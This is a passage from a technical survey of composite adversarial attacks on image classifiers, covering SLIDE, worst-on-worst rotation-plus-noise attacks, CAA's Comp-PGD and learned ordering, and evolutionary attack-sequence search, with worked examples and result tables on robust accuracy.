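3. Scale e to an L1 norm of 1, multiply it by the step size γ and add it to r.
4. Project r back onto the L1 ball.

With q at 99%, each step changes about 31 of the 3,072 values. In the five-value example, a percentile that keeps the three largest gradients gives the step (γ/3, −γ/3, γ/3, 0, 0). SLIDE also skips any value at 0 or 1 that the gradient would push past that limit.

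Tramèr and Boneh ran SLIDE for up to 1,000 steps on undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. For suitable values of q, it outperformed plain L1 PGD and a Frank-Wolfe attack by a wide margin. The Frank-Wolfe step size is proportional to 1/k at step k, and Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the large early steps leave the attack stuck at a poor local maximum. On their CIFAR-10 model trained on both kinds of noise, SLIDE reduced accuracy to 63.1%. EAD, an optimisation attack that needs more computation, reduced it to 63.0%.

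SLIDE still depends on useful gradients. On MNIST, the model that Tramèr and Boneh trained on L-infinity noise kept 66.9% accuracy against SLIDE but only 15.0% against the Pointwise Attack, which uses no gradients. Because of this gradient masking, they did not test the mixture of noises on MNIST.

The affine attack on CIFAR-10 keeps two separate perturbations, r₁ for the L1 noise and r∞ for the L-infinity noise, and updates them in alternation. For a given share β, one round goes as follows:

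- Take a SLIDE step on r₁ and project it onto the L1 ball with the budget β·ε₁.
- Take a sign step on r∞ and reset any value that exceeds (1 − β)·ε∞.

The attacked image is x + r₁ + r∞. At β = 1/2, the budgets are about 3.9 for the L1 noise and 2/255 for the L-infinity noise. Projecting each perturbation separately is easy, but projecting their sum onto the convex hull of the two balls would be harder. The attacker can choose any β from 0 to 1, so a thorough attack repeats the procedure for several values and keeps the worst image.

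### Why gradients search rotations badly

An attacker can compute gradients for RT too. A rotated pixel usually lands between grid positions, so the software fills each position with a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. The result changes smoothly with the angle and the two shifts, so the loss has a gradient with respect to all three.

Engstrom and colleagues compared three ways of using the same RT budget:

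- **First-order search** starts from random parameters and takes 200 gradient steps, each 1% of the parameter range.
- **Grid search** tries every combination on their grid of angles and shifts, 775 in all.
- **Worst-of-k** draws k random combinations and keeps the one on which the model does worst.

Grid search fooled the models far more often than the gradient method did, because a gradient method climbs only to the nearest of the many peaks in the loss. Noise attacks have this problem less often, probably because an attacker with 3,072 directions can usually find one that still increases the loss, while an attacker with only three soon cannot.

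Grid search is the better method and doesn't take much more computation, with 775 passes against about 400 for gradient search. It also needs only the model's outputs, so an attacker who cannot compute gradients can use it. However, it is infeasible for noise, where even two settings per pixel value would give 2 to the power of 3,072 combinations.

*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) later confirmed that grid search finds the most adversarial rotations and translations. Its finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly further, so a moderately fine grid already seems to capture most of the drop in accuracy.

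*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) attacked a vision system for aircraft by changing only the camera's roll angle, with limits from 2 to 30 degrees either way. Auto-PGD, the gradient attack inside AutoAttack, got stuck and did no better than random search. GeoRobust, a global optimiser that divides up the range of angles and uses a bound on how fast the output can change, found more damaging angles at every limit.

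### L-infinity noise on a rotated image

Tramèr and Boneh's affine attack combines the two kinds of search. For a given share β, it draws random rotations and translations within the reduced limits, runs an L-infinity attack with the rest of the budget on each moved image, and keeps the worst result. It compares the candidates after adding the noise, so it doesn't need to assume which rotation combines best with noise. However, the random draws can miss the few rotations that matter.

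Rowe and colleagues give both the noise and the rotation and translation their full budgets, and call their method worst-on-worst. They first search for the worst combination of rotation and translation without noise, then run PGD only on the resulting image. To evaluate a model on CIFAR-10, they search a grid of 12 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 300 combinations, and then run either 20 PGD steps or a stronger attack called Adaptive AutoAttack. During training, they replace the grid with ten random draws.

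The shortcut assumes that the rotation that does the most harm alone also does the most harm with noise added, as Rowe and colleagues acknowledge. A rough calculation shows when this fails. For a small noise budget ε, the loss after the best noise is approximately

L(T(x)) + ε·‖∇L(T(x))‖₁,

where T(x) is the rotated image and the second term is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values. Worst-on-worst maximises the first term and ignores the second. Suppose ε is 8/255 and the attacker compares two rotations:

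| Rotation | Loss without noise | Sum of absolute gradients | Approximate loss with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 20 | 1.2 + 0.63 = 1.83 |
| B | 0.9 | 60 | 0.9 + 1.88 = 2.78 |

Worst-on-worst picks A, although B ends up much worse. How often this happens on real networks has to be measured, and it probably varies with the training method, since adversarial training against noise tends to shrink the gradients. Each time it happens, the model looks more robust than it is.

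The grid is also fairly coarse. Twelve evenly spaced angles between −30 and 30 degrees are about 5.5 degrees apart, while the 31 angles that Engstrom and colleagues used are 2 degrees apart. With many narrow peaks in the loss, some will fall between the grid points.

A compromise would be to run PGD on, say, the ten worst rotations. This would take 300 passes for the grid and 400 for the noise, about twice as many as worst-on-worst. The attack would miss B only if nine other rotations also ranked worse than B before the noise was added.

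### Comp-PGD: tuning one perturbation type at a time

The composite adversarial attack (CAA) of Hsiung and colleagues chains up to six perturbation types and tunes their strengths with component-wise projected gradient descent (Comp-PGD), which applies the PGD idea to the parameter of each type. If δ is the current parameter, such as an angle or a brightness change, one update is

δ(t+1) = clip[ δ(t) + α·sign(∇L) ].

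The gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to δ. If δ leaves its interval, the clip function resets it to the nearest end. The starting value of δ is a random point in the interval. For noise, δ is an array with one number per pixel value, and the update is ordinary PGD.

Each operation changes the image as follows, with δ limited to the interval given in the first section. The result of every operation except rotation is then clipped to the valid range of the quantity changed, such as 0 to 1 for pixel values and saturation.

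| Type | Operation | Step size α at 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | hue + δ | π/4 |
| Saturation | saturation × δ | 0.075 |
| Brightness | pixel value + δ | 0.05 |
| Contrast | pixel value × δ | 0.075 |
| Rotation | turn by δ about the centre | 2.5° |
| L-infinity noise | pixel value + its own δ | 2/255 on CIFAR-10, 1/255 on ImageNet |

The step sizes follow from the rule that Hsiung and colleagues use, α = 2.5·(interval width)/(2T), where T is the number of steps. They set T to 10 for evaluation and 7 for training. The rotation interval, for example, is 20 degrees wide, which gives 2.5·20/20 = 2.5 degrees at 10 steps. When the image turns by δ, the pixel at position (i, j) in a square image with centre (c, c) moves to

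(c + (i − c)·cos δ + (j − c)·sin δ, c − (i − c)·sin δ + (j − c)·cos δ).

The published hue formula clips shifted hues at 360 degrees, which is red. Hue is an angle, so a shift past 360 degrees should instead continue from the start of the colour wheel. For example, shifting a blue pixel at 240 degrees by 180 degrees should make it yellow, at 60 degrees. Taken literally, the formula would turn that pixel red, along with every other pixel whose hue is above 180 degrees.

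A full run of CAA works through the chain in this way:

1. Choose an attack order.
2. Apply the first perturbation type to the image and tune its parameter with Comp-PGD.
3. Pass the resulting image to the next type and tune that one, until the chain is complete.
4. Choose a new order, by shuffling or by a learned schedule (the next section explains the schedule), and start again, for at most five rounds.

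During evaluation, the attack stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image. Without this early stopping, the success rate falls by about two percentage points. This rate is the share of initially correctly classified images that the attack makes the model misclassify. Hsiung and colleagues attribute the drop to the complicated shape of the loss. If the attack continues after succeeding, a later change may return the image to the correct class. They disable early stopping during training so that the model sees every perturbation type in the chain.

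### Separate or joint tuning

Comp-PGD tunes each perturbation type without accounting for the types applied after it. If hue comes first, the attack looks for the hue shift that does the most harm before any rotation or noise is applied. This is the same kind of shortcut as worst-on-worst, repeated for each type in the sequence.

The alternative is to fix the order, compute the gradient through the whole chain and update all the parameters at once. Hsiung and colleagues call this Ensemble-PGD. In principle, its best result is at least as good as that of separate tuning, because joint tuning can choose any combination that separate tuning can. But in their CIFAR-10 experiments it was weaker in almost every comparison. Against a ResNet-50 trained on L-infinity noise, the full chain with scheduled order succeeded on 72.0% of images with joint tuning and 95.8% with separate tuning. They suggest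 that the larger number of variables makes the optimisation harder.

Their results for an undefended ResNet-50 show that the joint search missed some adversarial examples that exist. Plain L-infinity noise fooled this model on 100% of images. The full chain can reproduce plain noise, so a good search would do at least as well. Ensemble-PGD reached only 91.5% with scheduled order and 80.7% with random order.

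Part of the gap may come from unequal computation. With six perturbation types and ten steps each, Comp-PGD computes 60 gradients per attack order, while Ensemble-PGD computed only ten if it also took ten steps. The experiment therefore shows that this form of joint tuning was weak, but not whether a joint search with more steps and restarts would outperform separate tuning.

### What the rotation result means for Comp-PGD

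Comp-PGD uses the gradient to search for a rotation, a method that Engstrom and colleagues found unreliable. Rotation has a single parameter, so the sign of the gradient only determines whether the angle increases or decreases, and every step has the same length. Suppose the loss has a small peak at 5 degrees and a much higher one at −8 degrees, and the search starts at 4 degrees. The first step goes to 6.5, the next goes back to 4, and the remaining eight steps alternate between these two angles, so the search never tries −8.

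A sweep would avoid this with almost the same amount of computation. Trying all 21 whole-degree angles from −10 to 10 takes 21 forward passes, compared with 20 passes for ten gradient steps. The same argument applies to the other four semantic changes, which also have one parameter each, and especially to hue. With a step of π/4, a hue search visits at most about eight points around the colour wheel, and it may leave most of them untried if it reaches a local peak first.

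Hsiung and colleagues compared their attack, CAA, with a grid search over all five semantic parameters at once. A grid with K values for each of N types needs K to the power of N images, so ten values for each of five types require 100,000. CAA with a fixed order, ten steps and five random restarts needed only 250 gradient steps and succeeded more often. This shows that a joint grid over five parameters is a poor use of computation, but it does not show whether a sweep over the angle alone, inside the chain, would beat the gradient step for rotation.

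The problem may be smaller here than in the RT experiments, because the rotation interval is a third as wide, the chain contains no translations, and the five restarts in the grid comparison gave the search more chances to start near a high peak. Hsiung and colleagues also traced Comp-PGD from 20 random starting points for each semantic type and concluded that it helps find the worst case. In the 2026 aircraft experiment, however, gradient search did no better than random search even at small angles. The robust accuracy that CAA reports for chains with rotation may therefore be somewhat too high, and measuring by how much would require a run that sweeps the angle.

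### A colour map, spatial warping and noise

A hue shift changes the hue of every pixel by the same amount. ReColorAdv, the colour attack from *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, instead uses a function f that maps each colour to a new one. Pixels of the same colour change in the same way, so edges and shading survive, and the attack can change pixels more than noise could without becoming obvious.

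Laidlaw and Feizi make f adjustable by placing a three-dimensional lattice in colour space and letting the attacker choose the new colour of each lattice point. A colour between lattice points maps to a weighted average of the new colours at the eight corners of the cube around it. A lattice with ten points along each axis, for instance, has 1,000 points and 3,000 adjustable numbers, about as many as noise on a CIFAR-10 image has. That is too many for a grid search, so the attack uses PGD.

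Two constraints keep the colours plausible. The first limits how far a colour may move along each axis of the colour space, and the attack enforces it by clipping, as in ordinary PGD. The second requires neighbouring lattice points to move in similar directions, so that if green becomes lighter, yellow-green does too. This is hard to enforce exactly, so Laidlaw and Feizi turn it into a penalty. The attacker minimises

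L_adv + λ·(sum over neighbouring lattice points of the difference between their shifts).

L_adv is meant to measure how far the correct class's score is ahead of the best wrong one, and it is zero once a wrong class leads. (The published formula swaps the two scores, so minimising it would favour the correct class.) The smoothness rule is only a penalty, so the attack has no hard limit on roughness, and a successful example may be slightly rougher than intended. This makes the perturbation set less sharply defined than an interval of angles or a noise budget.

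The choice of colour space also matters. Distances in red, green and blue (RGB) match perceived differences poorly, and in one example an attack in RGB left bright green patches. Laidlaw and Feizi preferred CIELUV, which separates brightness from colour and in which equal distances look roughly equally large. They also tried a space based on hue and saturation, but found it a poor match for perception and hard to differentiate through. Comp-PGD's hue and saturation steps require differentiating through that kind of space, which is one more reason to check them with a sweep.

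The colour map can be combined with spatial warping and additive noise. Warping moves each pixel by its own small displacement and, like the colour map, has to be smooth across the image. On CIFAR-10, the warp is described by 2,048 numbers, two for each of the 1,024 pixels. Each of the three perturbations keeps its own full budget.

Laidlaw and Feizi prove for a simple case that such a combination can produce images that neither part can produce alone. The function multiplies every pixel of a greyscale image by the same factor, between 1 − ε₂ and 1 + ε₂, and the noise changes each pixel by up to ε₁, where ε₁ is smaller than ε₂. The result holds if some pixel is brighter than ε₁/ε₂. For example, if two pixels have the value 0.8, with ε₁ = 0.03 and ε₂ = 0.1, brightening both to 0.88 and then adding noise can give 0.91 and 0.85. Noise alone cannot raise either pixel above 0.83, and multiplication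 alone would keep them equal.

### What the procedures cost

The table gives approximate passes per image, with some settings chosen for comparison. Tramèr and Boneh used 100 steps for each noise attack on its own, and the row for noise on every rotation uses the grid of 300 from Rowe and colleagues. The last row assumes that one gradient updates the colour map, the warp and the noise together.

| Procedure | Computation | Passes per image |
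|---|---|---|
| L1 with L-infinity noise | 100 rounds, two gradients each, one value of β | 400 |
| Noise on every rotation | 20 PGD steps on each of 300 rotations and shifts | 12,000 |
| Worst-on-worst | 300 rotations and shifts, then 20 PGD steps on the worst | 340 |
| CAA with six types | 10 steps per type, up to five orders | up to 600, plus the scheduling |
| Colour map, warp and noise | 100 steps, one gradient each | 200 |

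Restarts multiply these figures. Tramèr and Boneh used 20 random restarts for their noise attacks on CIFAR-10, which would bring the first row to 8,000 passes for each value of β. CAA often uses far fewer passes than its maximum because it stops early on images that are easy to attack.

Researchers accept the worst-on-worst shortcut because running the noise attack on every rotation takes 35 times as much computation. The difference matters most in training, where the attack has to run on every image in every epoch. Engstrom and colleagues estimated that a full grid search would make training 100 to 1,000 times slower, whereas the worst of ten random draws makes it about six times slower. Even with ten draws instead of a grid, Rowe and colleagues needed about 47 hours on one graphics processor to train a CIFAR-10 model on worst-on-worst examples, compared with 35 hours for L-infinity noise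 alone and 3 hours for ordinary training.

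## Does the order of the perturbations matter, and can it be learned?

Suppose an attacker raises the brightness of a pixel with the value 0.9 by 0.2 and multiplies it by a contrast factor of 0.7. If brightness comes first, the pixel would rise to 1.1, so the attack clips it to 1, and the contrast step lowers it to 0.70. If contrast comes first, the pixel falls to 0.63, and the brightness step raises it to 0.83. The strengths are the same, but the results differ by 0.13, about four times the usual noise budget of 8/255.

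Clipping accounts for a little over half of the gap. Without it, the first ordering would give 0.77. The remaining 0.06 arises because a contrast step that comes second also shrinks the added brightness.

The two orders are not equivalent, even if the attacker retunes the strengths for each. Let c be the contrast factor and b the brightness change, with b between -0.2 and 0.2. Without clipping, applying brightness first turns a pixel x into c·x + c·b, while applying contrast first turns it into c·x + b. With c = 1.3, the added term can reach 0.26 in magnitude if brightness comes first and 0.2 if contrast does. With c = 0.7, the limits are 0.14 and 0.2. Each order can therefore produce images that the other cannot, and the better order for the attacker depends on the image and the model.

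Some pairs of perturbations do commute. Hue and saturation are separate coordinates of a colour, so swapping adjacent hue and saturation steps gives the same final image. Five semantic perturbation types have 5! = 120 orders. Six types that include hue and saturation have 6! = 720 orders, but this symmetry reduces them to 600 distinct chains.

### Noise first or noise last

On ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues measured the effect of order by pairing L-infinity noise with one semantic change at a time and applying them in both orders. The table gives the attack success rate against a ResNet-50 trained on L-infinity noise.

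| Semantic change | Change first, then noise | Noise first, then change |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 72.3% | 64.6% |
| Saturation | 52.4% | 49.1% |
| Rotation | 60.6% | 52.5% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 50.9% |
| Contrast | 58.2% | 48.8% |

Noise alone, with 20 PGD steps, succeeded on 46.3% of images. Adding a contrast change raised the success rate by about 12 points when it came before the noise, but by only 2.5 points when it came after.

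This is probably because CAA tunes each perturbation type without regard to later ones. When noise comes last, CAA fits it to the image the classifier receives, but when noise comes first, CAA fits it to an image that the next step changes. A rotation, for example, blends neighbouring pixels and so averages out part of the noise. CAA can adjust only one parameter of the semantic step to make up for this.

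### How CAA learns an order

An order is a discrete choice, so it has no gradient. CAA therefore replaces the order with a table of weights, Z, that can change smoothly. Z has one row for each position in the chain and one column for each perturbation type. In this layout, a definite order is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere. CAA relaxes this to a doubly stochastic matrix, whose entries are non-negative and whose rows and columns each add up to 1.

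After each run through the chain, the scheduler updates the order as follows:

1. **Build a surrogate image.** Start from the original image x. At each position, apply every perturbation type to the current surrogate, using the strengths that Comp-PGD has already found, and average the results with the weights in that row of Z. In symbols, sᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ·Aⱼ(sᵢ₋₁; δⱼ), with s₀ = x.
2. **Compute the gradient.** Pass the last surrogate through the classifier and compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every entry of Z.
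3. **Update the weights.** Add the gradient to Z and take the exponential of each entry, which makes them all positive.
4. **Normalise.** Divide each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeat. This is Sinkhorn normalisation, and it turns any positive square matrix into a doubly stochastic one. CAA fixes it at 20 iterations.
5. **Choose an order.** Use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching problems, to give each position a different type so that the total weight is as large as possible.

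The published formula for the last step takes the largest entry in each row, which can fail to give a valid order. If the rows are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), it picks the first type twice and never picks the second. The Hungarian algorithm, which is named in the paper's text, gives the order 1, 2, 3 for these rows.

The surrogate is needed because an image made with one order contains no information about how the other types would have done in each position, but it is only a rough guide. If every step were linear, the surrogate would be a weighted average over all possible sequences, including those that repeat a type. Six types give 6⁶ = 46,656 sequences, of which only 720 (1.5%) are real orders that use each type once. The surrogate approaches a real chain only as each weight approaches 0 or 1.

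### A worked case with two types

We can run the scheduler by hand using only the pixel from the start of this section. Suppose a classifier's loss rises by 0.04 for every 0.01 that the pixel darkens, and that all four weights start at 0.5.

At the first position, brightness gives 1.0 and contrast gives 0.63, so the surrogate pixel is their average, 0.815. At the second position, brightness gives 1.0 again after clipping and contrast gives about 0.57, so the average is about 0.785, which neither real order produces.

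Each gradient is −4 times the rate at which the surrogate changes with that weight. For example, the rate for brightness in second place is 1.0, so the gradient is −4.

| Weight | Start | Gradient | After the exponential | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness first | 0.5 | −1.40 | 0.407 | 0.646 |
| Contrast first | 0.5 | −0.88 | 0.682 | 0.354 |
| Brightness second | 0.5 | −4.00 | 0.030 | 0.354 |
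| Contrast second | 0.5 | −2.28 | 0.168 | 0.646 |

All four gradients are negative because increasing any weight makes the surrogate brighter. Normalisation keeps only their relative sizes. The total weight is 1.29 for brightness then contrast and 0.71 for the reverse, so the Hungarian algorithm selects brightness first. This is correct here because that order gives a pixel value of 0.70 rather than 0.83, and the loss is higher for darker pixels.

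The update rule also flattens the weights, because it takes the exponential of values that already lie between 0 and 1. If the next gradient were zero, the weight of 0.646 would fall to 0.57, and even a weight of 1 would fall to 0.73. The latest gradient therefore largely determines the next order, and little carries over from earlier rounds.

### Learned order against random order

The comparison with random order is reasonably fair because both versions of CAA get up to five rounds. They differ in how they choose the next order, although the scheduled version also uses some extra computation on the surrogate. The table shows robust accuracy for some of the models that Hsiung and colleagues tested. "Semantic" means all five semantic changes, and "full" adds L-infinity noise. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

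| Dataset and model | Semantic, random | Semantic, scheduled | Full, random | Full, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, undefended | 59.7% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, trained on L-infinity noise | 31.5% | 21.3% | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34, TRADES | 16.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, trained on composite examples | 69.9% | 66.0% | 30.0% | 18.8% |
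| ImageNet, ResNet-50, trained on L-infinity noise | 14.0% | 9.0% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| SVHN, WideResNet-34, TRADES | 47.3% | 34.7% | 22.6% | 10.6% |

Hsiung and colleagues report that scheduling raises the attack success rate by an average of 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on ImageNet. Averaging their published rates over all models and both the semantic and full attacks gives the same figures. These averages include full attacks on undefended models that random order already fooled on every image, so scheduling could add nothing. In the other CIFAR-10 comparisons, the gain ranged from 3.8 to 17.2 points.

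To check that the gap was not due to the random starting points, they ran the full attack on CIFAR-10 ten times with different initialisations and compared the two kinds of order with paired t-tests. They report that robust accuracy was significantly lower with scheduled order for all models (p < 0.001). This can hardly be true of the undefended models, whose accuracy was 0.0% with either order.

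Scheduling also helped when the perturbation types were tuned jointly, which is the weaker method overall. It raised the full attack's success rate on the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 from 57.7% to 72.0%.

Whether the order is random or scheduled may affect which model looks most robust. For ten leading CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, the rank correlation between the two versions of CAA was only 0.16, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This estimate is imprecise because it covers only ten models.

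Part of the gain in the full attack could come simply from putting the noise late. A random shuffle of six types puts the noise last one time in six, so about 40% of the time it never does so in five rounds. A random-order attack with the noise fixed last would show how much of the gain this explains, but Hsiung and colleagues do not report one. Noise placement cannot explain the gains in the semantic attack, which contains no noise.

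### Nobody has checked the schedule against every order

The t-tests show that the scheduled order beats a random one, but not how close it comes to the best order. The appendix to the CAA paper does not compare the scheduler with trying every order. Its grid search varies only the perturbation strengths and uses a single fixed order, because N perturbations have N! possible orders.

For six types, trying all 720 orders with ten steps per type would take 43,200 gradient steps per image, 144 times the most that CAA uses for tuning. That is too many for a whole test set but manageable for a sample of 100 images. For three types, there are only six orders of 30 steps each, or 180 gradient steps in total, compared with up to 150 for five rounds of CAA. Hsiung and colleagues used the scheduler for their three-type attacks, but an exhaustive search would have taken almost as few steps and shown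 which order was strongest.

### Searching for one sequence in advance

CAA searches for an order during the attack. *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations* searches for a single good sequence beforehand and then reuses it. Its sequences have five to eight steps chosen from the five semantic types, with repeats allowed. This gives about 490,000 possible sequences, compared with 120 if each type is used exactly once.

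A type that appears twice gets half its budget each time, so that two rotations of up to 5 degrees replace one of up to 10. The search works in two stages:

- A genetic algorithm called NSGA-II keeps 20 sequences, recombines and mutates them over 20 generations, and favours those that lower the model's accuracy while changing the image little, as measured by L2 distance.
- A neighbourhood search then takes a promising sequence, tries every alternative type at each position in turn, and keeps any improvement. It then adds a step and tries again.

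The sequence it found for CIFAR-10 was rotation, saturation, hue, saturation, contrast, rotation, brightness. The table compares it with CAA on an undefended VGG19 network. The default order is hue, saturation, rotation, brightness, contrast.

| Attack | Success rate | Time for the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Default order, fixed | 53.4% | 51 s |
| Searched sequence, fixed | 67.7% | 46 s |
| Default types, scheduled by CAA | 77.7% | 381 s |
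| Searched sequence, scheduled by CAA | 85.2% | 315 s |

The scheduler found more adversarial examples than the fixed searched sequence but took about eight times as long, not counting the time spent on the search. An attacker has to run the search only once, because the sequence also worked on other networks. Against GoogleNet, it raised the success rate of the fixed attack from 44.5% to 66.3%.

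These figures do not separate the effect of order from that of length. An ablation on an ImageNet model trained with a fast form of adversarial training comes closer to doing so. Among orders that use each of the five types once, random search found one with a success rate of 25.8%, and neighbourhood search found one with 32.1%. Allowing longer sequences raised these rates to 43.6% and 55.0%, so repetition contributed more than order did.

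The proposed explanation is that each step starts from a new random value, so repeating a perturbation type gives the gradient search another chance to escape a poor local peak. A test with rotation alone supports this only weakly, since one, two and three rotations with the same total range succeeded on 8.3%, 8.7% and 9.7% of images.

Other explanations are possible. In the comparison, CAA took only two gradient steps per type instead of its usual ten, and the new method took one step per entry in the sequence. With so few steps, extra random starts probably help more than they would in a full-strength attack. Dividing a budget is also harder for changes that multiply. If two saturation steps can each scale by 0.85 to 1.15, together they can reach 1.15² ≈ 1.32, slightly above the original limit of 1.3.

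### Ordering attack algorithms instead of perturbation types

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) had already used the genetic algorithm NSGA-II for a different purpose in *Composite Adversarial Attacks*. They used it to chain attack algorithms, such as PGD and its variants, which mostly search for the same kind of noise. Each algorithm starts from the image the previous one produced. After each step, the method clips or rescales the total change to the original image if it exceeds the overall budget.

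The order therefore matters for a different reason than in CAA, where swapping two perturbation types changes which images the attacker can reach. In a chain of L-infinity algorithms, every order searches the same noise ball, and a perfect single algorithm would make the chain unnecessary. The order matters there only because real algorithms get stuck, and the point where one stops may be a good starting point for another.

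The method chooses three things for each of the N steps: the algorithm, its budget (one of eight values) and its number of iterations (also one of eight). With |A| algorithms to choose from, there are (8 × 8 × |A|)^N sequences. The L-infinity pool has six attacks and an option that does nothing, so a chain of three steps allows about 90 million. The search minimises

−(number of misclassified images) + α·(total number of iterations),

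where α sets how much the search penalises slow attacks. Mao and colleagues ran it on 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The best L-infinity sequence used the MultiTargeted attack, which pushes towards each wrong class in turn, for 50 iterations and then again for 25, followed by 125 iterations of an attack with a different loss function.

Against a CIFAR-10 model trained on L-infinity noise with a budget of 8/255, the results were as follows.

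| Attack | Robust accuracy | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Best single algorithm | 50.12% | 900 |
| Several algorithms, keeping the best result for each image | 49.58% | 800 |
| AutoAttack | 49.25% | 4,850 |
| Searched sequence | 49.18% | 800 |

The sequence was only slightly stronger than AutoAttack but needed about a sixth of the gradients. The gain was larger on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 40.03% to 38.30%. Searching for a new sequence for each model lowered accuracy by only about another 0.1 points on average, which suggests that one good sequence works for many models.

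Mao and colleagues also compared ways of searching. The accuracy figures appear to refer to the same CIFAR-10 model.

| Search method | Robust accuracy | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random sequences | 52.09% | 8 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.44% | 5 GPU-days |
| Bayesian optimisation | 50.02% | 5 GPU-days |
| NSGA-II | 49.18% | 3 GPU-days |

In the reinforcement-learning version, a small recurrent network proposed sequences and was rewarded according to how well they worked. The sequence it found was weaker than the best single algorithm. Since the search space includes each algorithm on its own, the poor result is due to the search, not the chains. Random search came last, but it had much less computing time than the other methods, so we can infer little from its rank about how it would do with equal time.

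One of their experiments does mix perturbation types. Its pool contained 17 image corruptions such as fog and blur, a rotation-and-shift attack, and a gradient-free noise attack. Two leading defences from a contest on telling birds from bicycles kept nearly 100% accuracy against each attack in the pool. The search found that two rounds of fog followed by noise cut the accuracy of both to nearly zero. The method set no limit on the total perturbation here, so two rounds of fog also change the image more than any single attack the defences had faced.

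Mao and colleagues illustrate five strong mixed sequences, all of which end with the noise attack. In a smaller example, a single-step noise attack after a rotation and shift gave an error rate 26% higher than choosing the better of the two attacks for each image. Both agree with the ImageNet results of Hsiung and colleagues, in which noise did more harm when applied last.

### Learned mixtures since 2024

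Later work on learned chains has also combined algorithms. Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, run ten noise attacks side by side at each stage, average the ten resulting images with learned weights, and pass the average to the next stage. A "do nothing" option lets the method skip a stage. Gradient descent trains the weights to minimise

1.3·(probability of the correct class) + 1.0·(1 − SSIM),

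where SSIM is a measure of how similar two images look, with 1 for identical images.

Each stage of DASH has the same form as a step of CAA's surrogate image, but the weights in a column need not add up to 1, so one attack can dominate several stages. More importantly, DASH uses the averaged image as its final attack, while CAA uses it only to choose an order. Averaging works for noise because the average of two slightly noisy copies of an image is another slightly noisy copy, but averaging an upright and a rotated photograph produces a double exposure. DASH's approach would therefore not work directly on chains that contain rotations, and CAA needs its last step, which turns the weights back into a real order.

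Against a robust CIFAR-100 model, DASH succeeded on 99.77% of images, averaged over tests with and without extra defences such as image compression. AdvAD, an earlier attack designed to be hard to see, averaged 79.14%. DASH's images were also closer to the originals by SSIM. Trained weights outperformed random ones, so learning them helped. But Nafi and colleagues limit the visual change through the SSIM term rather than a fixed norm budget, so their success rates are not comparable with robust accuracies at 8/255.

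CAA's scheduler and the 2023 evolutionary search still appear to be the main methods for ordering perturbation types, as opposed to algorithms. Reinforcement learning does not seem to have been seriously tried for this. It would suit this problem better than it suited the search by Mao and colleagues, since 720 orders are far fewer than 90 million sequences. With so few orders, though, an exhaustive search on a sample of images would be more informative.

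## How much accuracy do models trained on separate perturbation types lose?

A composite attack can lower a model's accuracy because it includes a perturbation type missing from the model's training, or because the mixture does damage that none of its parts does alone. The union attack helps to tell these causes apart. If a model withstands the union attack but fails against the mixture, the extra loss comes from the mixing.

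Suppose a model classifies 80% of images correctly, and of those, 60% are still classified correctly after a noise attack and 50% after a rotation. If the two attacks succeeded independently of each other, 30% of the correctly classified images would withstand both, so the accuracy would be 24%. Accuracy against a union attack is often higher than this estimate, because the images that are hard for a model tend to be vulnerable to both attacks. A composite attack that pushes accuracy well below the estimate therefore does more damage than the separate attacks would add up to. For example, a rotation can move an image closer to the decision boundary without crossing it, and a little noise can then push it across.

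### Noise with rotation and translation

Rowe and colleagues tested models that differ mainly in which perturbations they were trained on. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an undefended model and three models trained with TRADES at a weight of 6. The noise-trained model is the one that Zhang and colleagues published with TRADES. The noise attack is Adaptive AutoAttack. The composite attack applies the worst rotation and translation (RT) and then noise, both at full budget.

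| Training | No attack | Noise | RT | Union | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.7% | 0.0% | 25.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RT only | 94.9% | 0.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity noise only | 84.9% | 53.0% | 18.5% | 10.6% | 3.5% |
| Worse of noise and RT for each image | 84.7% | 50.7% | 77.4% | 49.9% | 14.3% |

The noise-trained model loses most of its accuracy because its training left out rotations. When the attacker can choose between noise and RT, its accuracy drops from 53.0% to 10.6%, close to the independent estimate of 11.6%. Mixing the two removes two thirds of the remaining accuracy.

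The last row is more informative because that model was trained on both types. It keeps 49.9% accuracy against the union, and almost every image that survives the noise also survives RT. The composite attack still cuts accuracy to 14.3%, compared with the independent estimate of 46.3%. So at least seven in ten of the images that survive both attacks separately are misclassified when the attacks are combined. Training that includes composite examples does better, as a later section explains.

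Union accuracy is also a poor guide to composite accuracy for comparing versions of the same model. On MNIST, raising the TRADES weight from 1 to 6 increased the union-trained model's accuracy against the union only slightly, from 89.7% to 91.3%, but doubled its accuracy against the composite attack, from 22.0% to 44.5%. On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 3 to 6 increased union accuracy from 46.5% to 49.9% and about doubled composite accuracy, from 7.0% to 14.3%.

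The strength of the noise attack also matters more when it is part of a composite attack. Replacing Adaptive AutoAttack with 20 steps of PGD raised the union-trained model's measured accuracy from 50.7% to 54.8% against noise alone, and from 14.3% to 20.4% against the composite attack. Composite results that rely on PGD therefore probably overestimate robustness.

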